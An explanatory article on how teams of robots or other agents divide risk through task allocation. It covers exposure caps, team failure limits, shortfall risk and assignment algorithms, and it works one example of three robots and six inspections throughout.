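# Dividing risk among cooperating agents through task allocation

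## What it means to divide risk by dividing tasks

Task allocation means deciding which member of a team does which piece of work. When the work is dangerous, this decision also determines who faces the danger. A robot sent into a flooded tunnel is more likely to be lost than one that waits at the entrance. Planners may want to limit the risk to any one robot, keep the whole team's chance of a loss below an agreed figure, or be fairly sure of getting a certain amount of work done. A plan that meets one of these aims can easily miss another.

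An agent is anything that does the work, such as a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software. A task is a unit of work that a planner can assign to an agent. In environmental monitoring, a task is often a single target or a region to cover, according to *A Survey of Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Robotic Environmental Monitoring* (2023). An assignment is a choice of which agent does which task. It can be written as a grid of zeros and ones, where the entry for agent i and task j is one if agent i takes task j. Ponda, Johnson and How (2012), in *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, add the usual rule that no two agents take the same task.

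### Exposure as a chance and as a dose

Exposure is the risk an agent takes on by doing its tasks, often a chance of failure. The definition of failure depends on the planner. In *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem*, Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2016) imagine robot vehicles carrying aid between sites in a war zone, where a vehicle fails if it disappears on the road and visits no more sites. In *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Shi and Sukhatme (2024) have robots capture moving targets, and a failed robot still works but needs inspection and repair.

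Exposure can also be a dose, which builds up while nothing goes wrong. Radiation is the standard case. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) separates the dose rate, which is how fast radiation arrives at a given moment, from the total dose that accumulates over time. Robots can take a lot of it. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, reports that one withstood 413 rem of gamma radiation in tests at Los Alamos without a system failure, a figure that *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) equates to 82 years of a human worker's annual limit. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose.)

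That annual limit is an example of an exposure budget, the most exposure one agent may take on over a stated period or mission. The US federal rule, in eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits*, sets it at 5 rems a year for an adult worker, apart from specially planned exposures. The budget covers all of a worker's jobs together. Under the same rule, in FindLaw's *Occupational dose limits for adults*, an employer must reduce the dose it may allow a worker in the current year by any occupational dose the worker received elsewhere.

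A budget of this kind gives no reason to reduce doses that are already below it. US regulators have therefore long applied a separate principle, that exposures should be "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop this principle and leave the dose limits unchanged (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A planner for robots can likewise cap exposure, minimise it, or do both.

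The two forms of risk combine differently. Radiation doses add up, so a worker who has taken 4 rems this year under a 5-rem limit has 1 left, however well the work went. To combine chances of failure, we multiply the chances of surviving each job, and a robot that finishes a dangerous job undamaged carries none of that job's risk into the next. A budget for a whole mission therefore has to count the risk of every job before anyone knows which jobs will cause damage.

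### Three robots and six inspections

For example, a team of three identical robots might have six inspection jobs to do in a damaged plant. The chances that a robot fails during these jobs are 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 percent, whichever robot does them. Each robot works through its own list of jobs. If it fails, the job it was doing and any later ones on its list go undone, but the inspections it has already finished still count.

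A 5 percent probability of failure means that if robots attempted the job many times under the same conditions, about one attempt in twenty would fail, although any single attempt either fails or does not.

Calculating a robot's risk over its whole list of jobs requires an assumption about how the jobs are related. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, and the chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. If the jobs are independent, a robot that takes the 5 percent job and the 2 percent job survives both with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so its exposure is 6.9 percent. Adding 5 and 2 gives 7 percent, which is slightly too high because a robot that fails on its first job never attempts its second.

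Planners can turn the multiplication back into addition by taking logarithms. Jorgensen and colleagues give each stretch of road a weight equal to minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. The weights along a route then add up just as doses do, and the route is acceptable if their sum is no more than minus the logarithm of the required survival probability. With natural logarithms, the 5 and 2 percent jobs weigh 0.0513 and 0.0202, or 0.0715 together, so they just fit under a 7 percent cap, which corresponds to 0.0726.

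Independence between robots is a stronger assumption than independence between one robot's jobs, and the results depend heavily on it. In an example from Jorgensen and colleagues, two robots each reach a site with probability 0.96. The chance that at least one gets there is 0.9984, because the chance that both fail is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Both robots then drive home over the same two stretches of road, but the model still treats their risks as independent. That seems reasonable if the danger is a loose rock that may or may not fall, but not if it is an ambush.

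Suppose one robot in the inspection team takes the 5 and 2 percent jobs, another takes the 4 and 3 percent jobs, and the third takes the 3 and 1 percent jobs. Their exposures are 6.9, 6.9 and 4.0 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three robots is about 1 in 5,300. If a single cause, such as a flood, accounts for the failures, that chance could be as high as 4 percent, or 1 in 25, even though each robot's exposure is the same. The calculations that follow assume independence.

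### Three limits that planners confuse

Suppose the inspection team has three limits, with figures chosen for illustration. One is an exposure budget, which allows each robot at most a 7 percent chance of failing during the mission. Jorgensen and colleagues impose this kind of limit by requiring every vehicle's chance of returning to stay above a threshold.

The team failure limit, here 10 percent, is an upper bound on the probability that at least one agent in the team fails. Its technical name is a joint chance constraint, which Williams and Ono (2011) define in *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon* as a limit on the probability of a violation by any of the agents. Shi and Sukhatme require the product of the robots' probabilities of staying intact to be at least some threshold.

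Finally, someone has promised the plant's owner at least five of the six inspections, and the chance of breaking that promise must not exceed 10 percent. Shortfall risk is the probability that the team's total result falls below a promised level. Ponda and colleagues fix the shortfall risk that the planner will tolerate, ε, and look for the highest level y that the team's total will exceed with probability at least 1 − ε.

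The table applies all three limits to five plans.

| Plan | Highest exposure of any robot (budget 7%) | Chance that any robot fails (limit 10%) | Chance of fewer than five inspections (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5+2, 4+3, 3+1, safer job first | 6.9% | 16.7% (over) | 6.3% |
| 5+2, 4+3, 3+1, riskier job first | 6.9% | 16.7% (over) | 11.6% (over) |
| 5+4, 3+3, 2+1, safer job first | 8.8% (over) | 16.7% (over) | 8.1% |
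| One robot does 3, 3, 2 and 1; nobody does 5 and 4 | 8.7% (over) | 8.7% | 100% (over) |
| 3+2 and 3+1; nobody does 5 and 4 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 100% (over) |

The figure of 16.7 percent turns up in every plan that includes all six jobs, and this is no accident. The team avoids any failure only if some robot survives each of the six jobs, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.833, whoever does what. Passing jobs around moves the risk from one robot to another and leaves the team's total chance of a failure where it was. An exposure budget can therefore hold for every robot while the team breaks its own limit by a wide margin. (A budget of 6 percent is also possible with all six jobs, and it would not help the team figure at all.)

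This depends on the robots being identical. In Shi and Sukhatme's capture problem, the chance of damage depends on the robot's size relative to its target, so a better match lowers the risk to both the robot and the team. With identical robots, the inspection team can get its risk under 10 percent only by skipping at least two jobs, since skipping just the riskiest one still leaves 12.4 percent. But then it cannot deliver five inspections. No plan meets all three limits, so somebody has to relax one of them or find safer robots.

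The first two rows have the same assignment and differ only in the order of work, yet the shortfall risk nearly doubles. The team loses two inspections if a robot fails on its first job but only one if it fails on its second, so the dangerous job is best left until last. Exposure budgets and team failure limits don't capture this effect, because they depend only on whether a robot fails and not on when. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (Simon, Richley and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect on a map, where a team that wants the most reward visits the safer and richer areas earlier in the mission.

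The order of the jobs also has little effect on the average result. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected number of finished inspections is 5.76 with the safer jobs first and 5.70 with the riskier jobs first, so a planner who looked only at expected values might reasonably think the order unimportant. Ponda and colleagues point out that the plan with the best expected result can still turn out badly on the one occasion when the team carries it out. Planning for the worst case removes that danger but is usually too cautious. In the inspection example it would be useless, since in the worst case all three robots fail on their first job. Zhou and Tokekar (2021), in *Multi-Robot Coordination and Planning in Uncertain and Adversarial Environments*, call the average and the worst case two extremes and describe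 a recent trend towards measures in between, such as the chance constraint and the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes.

Protecting the robots can conflict with keeping the promise to the owner. The plan in the bottom row of the table puts the robots at the least risk but is certain to break that promise. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* (2021) presents a task allocation method designed around this conflict. When a task has a minimum requirement that safer allocations are unlikely to meet, the method switches to a riskier one.

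Researchers disagree on whether individual robots need a risk cap. Simon and colleagues start from the problem that Jorgensen and colleagues set, remove the survival threshold for each robot, and say in a footnote that they accept one uncrewed robot bearing much more risk than another. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, give all the agents one shared bound on the sum of their risks. They do this because one agent in a search and rescue mission may have to enter the dangerous zone while the others stay out of it, and equal caps would probably make the mission impossible. If the plan seems too harsh on one agent, they propose tightening the shared bound. This lowers the most risk any agent can take, but it also restricts agents that were not at excessive risk, and one agent can still use most of what remains. That may be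 acceptable for machines, but the radiation rules for workers protect each person separately.

### Where the subject comes from

Of the three fields that supply most of the ideas, multi-robot task allocation is the most direct source. Engineers were building systems to coordinate several robots well before there was a theory behind them. In *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2021) date the first solid mathematical model to the early 2000s. They use Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić's classification, which sorts problems by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the planner assigns work for the present moment or over a period of time. They study budgets for the whole team, for each task and for each robot, but these budgets limit quantities such as distance or money, not the chance of a loss.

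Chance-constrained planning deals with decisions that must satisfy a condition with at least a stated probability. It supplies the team failure limit and the mathematics of shortfall risk. When several agents share one such limit, it must be divided among them. Williams and Ono (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement*, drew on economics to propose a planning algorithm that divides risk through a kind of market.

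Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of groups whose members can gain by acting together and must then divide the gain or the cost. Aziz and colleagues note a link between task allocation and one of its topics, the formation of coalitions. Its questions about division also apply to the inspection team. One robot has to take the 5 percent job, and the three limits do not determine whether that robot or its owner should get anything in return.

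## Assigning tasks when each agent has an exposure cap

The planner has to assign all six jobs, so any job that one robot avoids, including the 5 percent job, goes to another. If each robot has an exposure budget (a cap), the planner must assign all the jobs without pushing any robot over its cap.

### Writing the problem down

Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if robot i takes job j and 0 if it does not. Let eᵢⱼ be the exposure that robot i takes on by doing job j, cᵢⱼ the cost of the work in energy or time, and Bᵢ the robot's cap. The planner chooses the zeros and ones so as to

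minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every job j, and

Σⱼ eᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ for every robot i.

The first condition requires each job to go to exactly one robot. The second limits each robot's total exposure to its cap. Operations researchers call this the generalised assignment problem. If the planner may leave some jobs undone, "equal to 1" becomes "at most 1" and the aim is usually to maximise total reward.

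Often nobody knows what the cap should be. The planner can then drop the costs, replace every Bᵢ with a single unknown z, and look for the assignment with the smallest z. This is the min-max version of the problem, and its answer is the lowest common cap the team can meet with all the jobs assigned. If a regulator sets a cap below that minimum, no assignment of the jobs will meet it.

With doses and identical robots, the sum of the exposures is the same for every assignment, so minimising it, though simpler, would not help choose between them. *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* similarly maximises the success probability of the task most likely to fail, because an average or a sum would not discourage very unequal chances. In 100 simulated problems with three tasks each, the success probabilities varied considerably less than under the comparison methods, but the calculation took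 about 3 seconds instead of 0.4.

The min-max version minimises only the highest exposure, z, so it can leave the other robots with more risk than necessary. If one job carries a 10 percent risk, z is at least 10 percent, and the planner can load every other robot up to that level without raising z. The usual remedy is to hold the highest exposure at its minimum, then minimise the second highest, and so on down the team. Cooperative game theory addresses the separate question of whether the result is fair.

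### Making chances of failure add up

Chances of failure fit the cap condition once the planner replaces them with the logarithmic weights that Jorgensen and colleagues use for roads. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that robot i fails on job j, and the jobs are independent, the product of (1 − pᵢⱼ) over the robot's list must be at least 1 − Bᵢ. In logarithms this becomes

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ −ln(1 − Bᵢ), where wᵢⱼ = −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ).

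This condition has the same form as the dose condition, with different numbers, so a method that solves one problem also solves the other. No approximation is involved. For small risks the weight is close to the probability (0.0101 for a job with a 1 percent risk), but it grows faster than the probability, reaching 0.69 at 50 percent and 2.30 at 90 percent.

The six inspections have weights of 0.0513, 0.0408, 0.0305, 0.0305, 0.0202 and 0.0101, which total 0.1833. A third of that is 0.0611, or an exposure of 5.93 percent, so at least one robot must take on at least that much. Pairing the jobs as 5+1, 4+2 and 3+3 gives exposures of 5.95, 5.92 and 5.91 percent, and no plan has a lower maximum. If the robot with the 5 percent job does any other job, its exposure is at least 5.95 percent. If it does no other job, the other two robots must share the remaining five, and one of them ends up above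 6.3 percent.

There are only 3⁶ = 729 ways to give six jobs to three robots, so we can also check every one. Of these, 66 keep every robot within a 7 percent cap. Only 6 keep every robot within 6 percent, and those 6 are the same division with the robots' names swapped. Balancing the risk does not reduce reliability here. If each robot does its safer job first, the chance of finishing fewer than five inspections is 6.3 percent, the same as for the less even plan of 5+2, 4+3 and 3+1.

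### What dividing the work leaves unchanged

The team's total weight is 0.1833 however the robots divide the six jobs, so the team's chance of at least one failure stayed at 16.7 percent in every plan that included all six jobs. No cap can lower that figure as long as the risks are independent and each job carries the same risk for every robot.

Dividing risk evenly can increase the average number of robots lost. Simon and colleagues score a plan partly by the expected number of surviving robots, which is the sum of their survival probabilities. When the product of these probabilities is fixed, as it is here, their sum is smallest when they are all equal, so the balanced plan is the worst by this measure. It loses 0.178 robots on average, against 0.167 if one robot does all six jobs. The gap is small because the risks are small, and it grows with riskier jobs. If two jobs each carry a 50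 percent risk, one robot doing both has a 75 percent chance of being lost, so the team loses 0.75 robots on average. If two robots take one job each, the team loses one on average. The chance of losing at least one robot is 75 percent in both cases.

Concentrating the danger on one robot leaves more survivors on average, because a team can't lose the same robot twice. But it also means fewer completed tasks, because when a robot fails, nobody finishes its list. One robot working through all six inspections from safest to riskiest completes 5.52 of them on average, while the balanced team completes 5.76. Because these goals conflict, Simon and colleagues search for the set of plans whose expected reward can't be raised without lowering the expected number of survivors, and leave the choice among them to a person.

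### Why the best assignment is hard to find

Checking every case soon becomes impractical. Three robots and 20 jobs allow about 3.5 billion assignments, and each further job triples the number.

No one has found a fast method that works in all cases, because the min-max problem includes a scheduling problem that is known to be hard. In the scheduling problem, a factory has several identical machines and a list of jobs with known running times, and the manager wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Replacing machines with robots and running times with exposures gives the min-max problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case in a time growing only as a polynomial in the size of the problem would lead to similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known. Even the two-machine case is NP-hard, because it includes deciding whether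 a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Using probabilities of failure doesn't make the problem easier, since suitable probabilities can make the logarithmic weights proportional to any list of numbers.

In practice, the difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. If two workers' doses come in whole millirems (thousandths of a rem) and the cap is 5 rem, a planner can list the totals one worker could reach in a table of about 5,000 entries, filling it in one job at a time. This method becomes impractical as the team grows. Aziz and colleagues prove one of their hardness results from 3-partition, the problem of sorting a list of numbers into triples with equal sums, which stays hard even when the numbers are small. Their proof concerns a budget for each task, with three robots working on every task. The same construction works for robots with caps if jobs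 and robots swap roles and every number lies between a quarter and a half of the target, so that only triples can add up to it exactly.

Aziz and colleagues also study a budget for each robot, but in their model a robot does at most one task. Its budget therefore only rules out tasks that would exceed it individually, and nothing accumulates across tasks. The difficulty instead lies in assembling a group for each task when there are too few robots for all of them. The table gives their results for completing as many tasks as possible, where m is the number of tasks and q is the largest number of robots that any task needs.

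| Case | Result for robot budgets |
|---|---|
| A task costs every robot the same | Solvable in time proportional to m log m |
| No task needs more than two robots | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Every task needs the same number of robots, three or more | NP-hard |
| General case | A greedy method completes at least 1/(q + 1) of the best possible number of tasks |

The greedy guarantee is provably close to the best that any fast method can offer, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution. The second row is the most useful for exposure caps. If each robot does one dangerous job and each job needs one robot, the planner can delete the robot-job pairs that would break a cap and quickly find a matching among the rest. The problem becomes harder when each robot does several jobs and its exposure adds up.

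### How greedy assignment goes wrong

A greedy method builds a plan by taking whatever looks best at each step, and it never revises earlier choices. To balance exposure, the natural version assigns jobs from most to least dangerous, giving each one to the robot with the least exposure so far. On the six inspections, it finds the best division: 5+1, 4+2 and 3+3.

The method fails on a smaller example. Suppose two robots each have a cap of 6 and the jobs carry doses of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The method gives each robot a 3 and then a 2, which leaves each with 1 unit of room. The last job therefore takes one of them to 7, even though the team has 2 units of room in total. Giving one robot both 3s and the other all three 2s would keep both within their caps. This is the method's worst case for two identical machines, since Ronald Graham proved in 1969 that the largest load it gives either machine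 is never more than 7/6 of the best possible. Exceeding the cap by a sixth may be acceptable for electricity bills, but not when the cap is a legal limit.

Greedy methods do worse when costs differ between robots. Suppose jobs 1 and 2 have costs of 1 and 2 for robot A, and 2 and 100 for robot B. A greedy method chooses the lowest-cost pair first, so it assigns job 1 to A and job 2 to B, for a total of 101. Swapping the jobs would reduce the total to 4. Aziz and colleagues found that an earlier robotics paper had wrongly concluded that its greedy method was optimal, because it assumed that the lowest-cost pair always belongs to some lowest-cost overall assignment.

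Greedy planning has a useful guarantee for some problems. Jorgensen and colleagues plan routes for one vehicle after another, each with its own required chance of returning, to maximise the expected number of sites that at least one vehicle visits. Each extra vehicle adds less, because more of the sites it visits have probably been reached already. Because of these diminishing returns, the greedy total is at least 1 − e^(−p) of the best possible, where p is the required survival probability, provided that the planner can find the best route for a single vehicle. At p = 0.95 that is 61 percent. Finding a single best route is itself hard, and an approximate route-finder lowers the figure. They ran the method on a map of 900 sites with 25 robots. The guarantee applies to the expected number of sites visited, and every route meets its cap by construction. The team doesn't have to visit every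 site, so the planner never has to assign a last job that would put any vehicle over its cap.

### When the risk depends on who goes, and when

The discussion so far has assumed that each job carries a fixed risk. But when a fire spreads while robots work, the danger of visiting a room depends on the robot's other jobs and how long it takes to get there. *Multi-robot task allocation for safe planning against stochastic hazard dynamics* (Tihanyi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) handles this by splitting the problem into two stages.

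In the first stage, a planner takes one robot and one list of targets and calculates the movements that give the best chance of visiting all of them and reaching the exit without entering a hazardous square. It works backwards from the end of the mission, one time step at a time. Tracking every possible shape of the fire would be hopeless, so the method estimates from simulated fires how likely each step is to take the robot into danger. The second stage divides the targets among the robots to maximise the product of their success probabilities. A "forward" greedy version starts with empty lists and adds one target at a time, and a "reverse" version starts with every target on every robot's list and removes them. (The robots can carry out either version as an auction.)

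The main test had three robots, five targets and five fire sources on a 17-by-13 grid. Trying every allocation took 4 hours and 53 minutes and found one with a success probability of 0.717. The reverse version found the same allocation in 29 minutes, and the forward version reached 0.699 in 7 minutes. Neither version is reliably better. The paper's theory gives the reverse version the stronger guarantee when the best possible probability is at most one half, but in one such case, where the best was 0.379, the forward version reached 0.364 and the reverse version 0.354.

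Unlike in the inspection example, the assignment changes the team's risk here, because a robot that starts nearer to a target can leave before the fire arrives. The product only approximates that risk, since all the robots face the same fire. Tihanyi and colleagues argue that the true chance that all succeed should be at least as high as the product. If one robot gets through, the fire has probably not spread far, so the others are more likely to get through too.

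The method does not set an exposure cap for each robot. In the case where the best success probability is 0.379, the safest allocation for the team gives three targets to one robot, two to another and none to the third. A planner could add caps by rejecting any list of targets that makes a robot's own success probability too low, but this might rule out the safest plan for the team.

Shi and Sukhatme set a single limit for the whole team, and taking logarithms gives it the same form as a robot's cap. The weights of all the chosen robot–target pairs must add up to no more than −ln δ, where δ is the required probability that every robot stays intact. This condition makes an otherwise easy matching problem NP-hard. Their greedy method repeatedly picks the pair with the most reward per unit of weight and stops as soon as the next pick does not fit within the limit, so it can miss a large reward.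 For example, with a limit of 10, it would take a reward of 2 at a weight of 1, find that a reward of 10 at a weight of 10 no longer fits, and stop.

They focus mainly on people who overrule the plan. If a supervisor suggests a different allocation, their algorithm finds the smallest change in the risk settings that would have made the greedy method choose that allocation. It adjusts δ and two numbers that describe how people distort probabilities. In one example with ten robots and four targets, the team starts with undistorted probabilities and δ = 0.8, and the supervisor suggests a bolder allocation. The fitted settings lower δ to 0.75 and also give less weight to the riskier captures. A capture that leaves the robot intact 80 percent of the time would have used the whole allowance before, and now uses 60 percent of it. In tests with eight robots and eight targets, the results were close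 to those of an exhaustive search that took 5 to 10 minutes. A random generator produced the suggestions in these tests, so they show that the algorithm can fit a supervisor's choices but not that the choices were wise. If a planner loosens a cap to match each bold suggestion, the cap may no longer limit risk.

### Sending a second robot

If an inspection succeeds when at least one robot finishes it undamaged, sending a second, independent robot to the 5 percent job raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9975. But the second robot also takes on 5 percent exposure, and the team's chance of at least one robot failure rises from 16.7 to 20.9 percent.

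The caps limit how many repeat visits the team can make. Three caps of 7 percent allow a total weight of 0.2177, and the six jobs use 0.1833, which leaves 0.0344. That is too little for a second visit to the 5 percent job but enough for one to a 3 percent job, if the robots' lists are 5+2, 4+3 and 3+3+1 and two different robots visit the repeated site. Each extra robot also adds less than the one before. In the five-site example from Jorgensen and colleagues, one robot visits 3.88 sites on average and a second raises the average to 4.905, so a third could add less than 0.1 and would face much the same dangers.

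Holding the second robot back adds much less risk. If it goes in only when the first one fails, the inspection still succeeds with probability 0.9975, but the backup's extra exposure is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, and the team's chance of at least one failure stays at 16.7 percent. This works only if someone notices the failure and there is time for a second attempt. The first failure may also mean that the job is more dangerous than anyone thought.

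Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, test a compromise in a simulated disaster where search robots may need a larger robot to clear debris from their path. Their method gives the clearing robots useful work near the searches most likely to need them, rather than sending one along on every search. This raised the expected value of the mission by up to 15 percent over methods that assign spare robots to the uncertain tasks. The tests involve uncertainty about what a task will require, not about whether robots survive, so the figure shows how much work is lost to redundancy but doesn't measure exposure.

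When robots fail often, it can be better to send more of them on shorter trips. In *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025) simulate robots mapping hidden hazards when the only information from each trip is whether the robot came back. They keep the total at 105 steps and compare 15 robots taking 7 steps each with 7 taking 15, 5 taking 21 and 3 taking 35. The 15 short trips reduced uncertainty about the map fastest and by the largest amount.

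The cheaper robots have a 10 percent chance of breaking down at every step, apart from any hazards. A robot has a 2.5 percent chance of surviving 35 steps but a 48 percent chance of surviving 7, so the short trips cut each robot's exposure by almost half. The chance that the whole team avoids a breakdown stays at 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 1 in 64,000, because the team takes 105 steps in total either way. The number of robots lost rises, on average, from about 2.9 of 3 to about 7.8 of 15. The short trips are better if robots are cheap and information is scarce, but a team with a strict limit on losses would choose the long ones.

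Exposure can also come from time spent in the field, whatever the robot is doing. In *PRoID*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulate robots that explore buildings and must carry their maps back to a base, since a robot that fails loses any data it has not delivered. Each robot estimates how much data it would deliver per unit of time if it returned now and if it explored further first. It multiplies each rate by its chance of surviving to deliver the data, then compares the results.

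In the milder of the two failure settings, a robot has about a 42 percent chance of lasting the full mission. Two robots that return only at the end deliver 18.8 percent of the map on average, and two that follow the survival-weighted rule deliver 42.8 percent. With five robots, the figures are 66.4 and 71.4 percent. A bigger team therefore makes up for most of the harm done by a poor return rule, but it puts more robots at risk. Without failures, two robots deliver about the same share of the map whether they return only at the end (58.4 percent) or follow the version of the rule that ignores survival (58.2 percent). The survival-weighted rule's advantage with two robots thus comes from protecting data that a failure would destroy.

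### Rotating people through dangerous jobs

Employers faced this assignment problem with human workers long before it arose with robots. Suppose a repair in a radiation area involves a dose of 12 rem. One worker can't do it under the annual limit of 5 rem, but three workers who split it evenly receive 4 rem each. The total is still 12 rem, for the same reason that passing inspections between robots left the team's weights unchanged. If each worker also receives 0.2 rem on the way in and out, the total rises to 12.6 rem for three workers, compared with 12.2 rem for one.

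Rotating workers between jobs helps only if the jobs differ in exposure. *Beyond Blast Injury*, a review of the toxic exposures that bomb disposal workers face, warns that moving people between two high-exposure tasks does not reduce their dose. It recommends alternating high-exposure tasks with low-exposure ones and checking the result with personal monitors. For example, if one job gives 6 units a day and another gives 2, two workers who swap at midday get 4 units each, but if both jobs give 6, each worker still gets 6.

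Studies of physical strain are more optimistic about rotation. *Designing Cyclic Job Rotations to Reduce the Exposure to Ergonomics Risk Factors* breaks a worker's risk into magnitude, duration and frequency, and notes that rotation can affect the last two. *A Game-Theory Method to Design Job Rotation Schedules to Prevent Musculoskeletal Disorders* describes the aim as reducing the exposure of all workers rather than protecting a particular one. Rotation can do this for strain because a tired shoulder recovers while the worker does a job that uses the legs. A radiation dose stays on the worker's record, so rotation can lower one person's total only by raising someone else's. Even for strain, the evidence is mixed. The game-theory paper cites a study of 422 assembly lines at Hyundai Motor Company in which rotation was especially effective at preventing disorders in workers under 45 but had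 no evident effect in older ones.

The benefit of spreading a dose across several people depends on how harm grows with dose. If harm begins only above some threshold, keeping everyone below it prevents the harm. If harm is proportional to dose, three people at 4 rem each have the same total expected illness as one person at 12 rem, so rotation spreads the risk without reducing the total. Individual limits don't account for this difference, which is one reason to limit the total dose as well.

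For robots, the period that a cap covers matters as much as its size. A robot that does one job a day with a 5 percent risk of failure stays within a 7 percent daily cap, but it has a 79 percent chance of failing within 30 days. If the 7 percent cap covered the whole month, the robot could take on only about 0.24 percent risk a day, and the planner would have to spread those 30 jobs over more than 20 robots.

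## Turning a limit on team failure into a budget for each agent

Assignment methods take each robot's cap as given. If the planner mainly cares about the chance that anything goes wrong in the team, someone must first choose caps that keep that chance within the team's failure limit. Engineers call this step risk allocation.

### A split that holds under any dependence

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, derive the standard split in a few lines. Let Fᵢ be the event that agent i fails, and let S be the team failure limit. The planner wants

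P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ S.

The left-hand side depends on how the failures are related, which planners rarely know. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, replaces it with a sum that does not:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

The planner then gives each agent an exposure budget Δᵢ, requires P(Fᵢ) ≤ Δᵢ, and chooses the budgets so that

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ S.

If every agent keeps to its budget, the agents' failure probabilities add up to at most S, so the chance that at least one agent fails is also at most S.

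The union bound follows from comparing the number of failures in each possible mission outcome with an indicator that is 1 if any agent fails and 0 if none does. The number of failures is never smaller than the indicator, so its average can't be smaller either. The indicator's average is the probability that at least one agent fails. The average number of failures is the sum of the agents' failure probabilities, because averages add up even when events depend on each other. The bound therefore holds whether the failures are unrelated, one failure causes the rest, or one rules out the others.

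For the inspection team, splitting a 10 percent limit equally gives each of the three robots a budget of 3.33 percent. The team must still skip the 5 and 4 percent jobs. The other four jobs fit if two robots take a 3 percent job each and the third takes the 2 and 1 percent jobs. Equal budgets rule out the earlier plan, which paired one 3 percent job with the 2 percent job and the other with the 1 percent job, because one robot would have an exposure of 4.9 percent. The team's risk is 8.7 percent under either plan, and budgets of 5, 4 and 1 percent would allow the earlier one. Equal budgets are therefore only a starting point, and a penalty on risk can help the planner find better ones.

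Without knowing how the failures are related, we can't safely let the agents' budgets add up to more than S. Suppose ten robots receive ten new batteries, and there is a 10 percent chance that exactly one battery is faulty; otherwise none are. Each robot has a 1 percent chance of getting the faulty battery. The sum of the robots' risks is usually higher than the team's risk because failures can overlap, but here at most one robot can fail, so the team's risk is exactly the sum, 10 percent.

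Planners use the same inequality to divide risk over time or between safety requirements. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies it to the separate constraints on a controller. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a version for a single learning agent, in which the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of time steps spent in unsafe states. This bound can be very loose. If a robot has a 1 percent chance of driving into a danger zone and staying there for 20 steps, that risk adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

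### A larger budget when failures are independent

If the agents fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is the product of their chances of surviving. The budgets then need to satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δₙ) ≥ 1 − S,

and n equal budgets can each be as large as

Δ = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n).

With this split, independent agents that use their whole budgets bring the team's risk to exactly S. With ten agents and a 10 percent limit, each budget rises from 1 to 1.05 percent. With a 50 percent limit, it rises from 5 to 6.70 percent.

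The larger budgets are unsafe when at most one robot can fail, as in the battery example. If each robot has a 1.05 percent chance of failing, the team's risk is 10.5 percent. If each uses its full budget of 6.70 percent, the team's risk is 67 percent, which exceeds the 50 percent limit. The same problem arises when an attacker has only one missile, because each vehicle the attacker spares makes an attack on the others more likely.

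The product split doesn't require full independence. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) proves that it is enough to put the agents in some order and check that each one's chance of failing, given that all the earlier ones survived, is within its budget. A shared storm usually passes this check, because a storm is less likely if nine robots survived. The faulty battery fails the check, because if each of ten robots has a 1 percent chance of having it and nine turn out to have sound batteries, the tenth robot's chance rises to 1.1 percent.

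When the team limit is low, assuming that agents fail independently barely increases each agent's budget. With a limit of 1 percent and ten agents, each budget rises from 0.1 to 0.1005 percent, which is too small a gain to justify an assumption that may be false.

### How much of the limit goes unused

The union bound often leaves part of the limit unused. Ten agents with budgets of 1 percent each have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one failure if their failures are independent, which is close to the 10 percent limit. If they always fail together, the chance is only 1 percent, and each agent could have taken ten times as much risk. With a 50 percent limit and budgets of 5 percent, the chance is 40.1 percent if failures are independent and 5 percent if all agents fail together. Unless the limit is high, most of the unused risk therefore comes from dependence between failures.

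For unreliable agents, the bound may provide no guarantee. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of four components that each work 75 percent of the time. Their failure probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the guaranteed chance that all four work is zero. If the components failed independently, the chance would be 32 percent.

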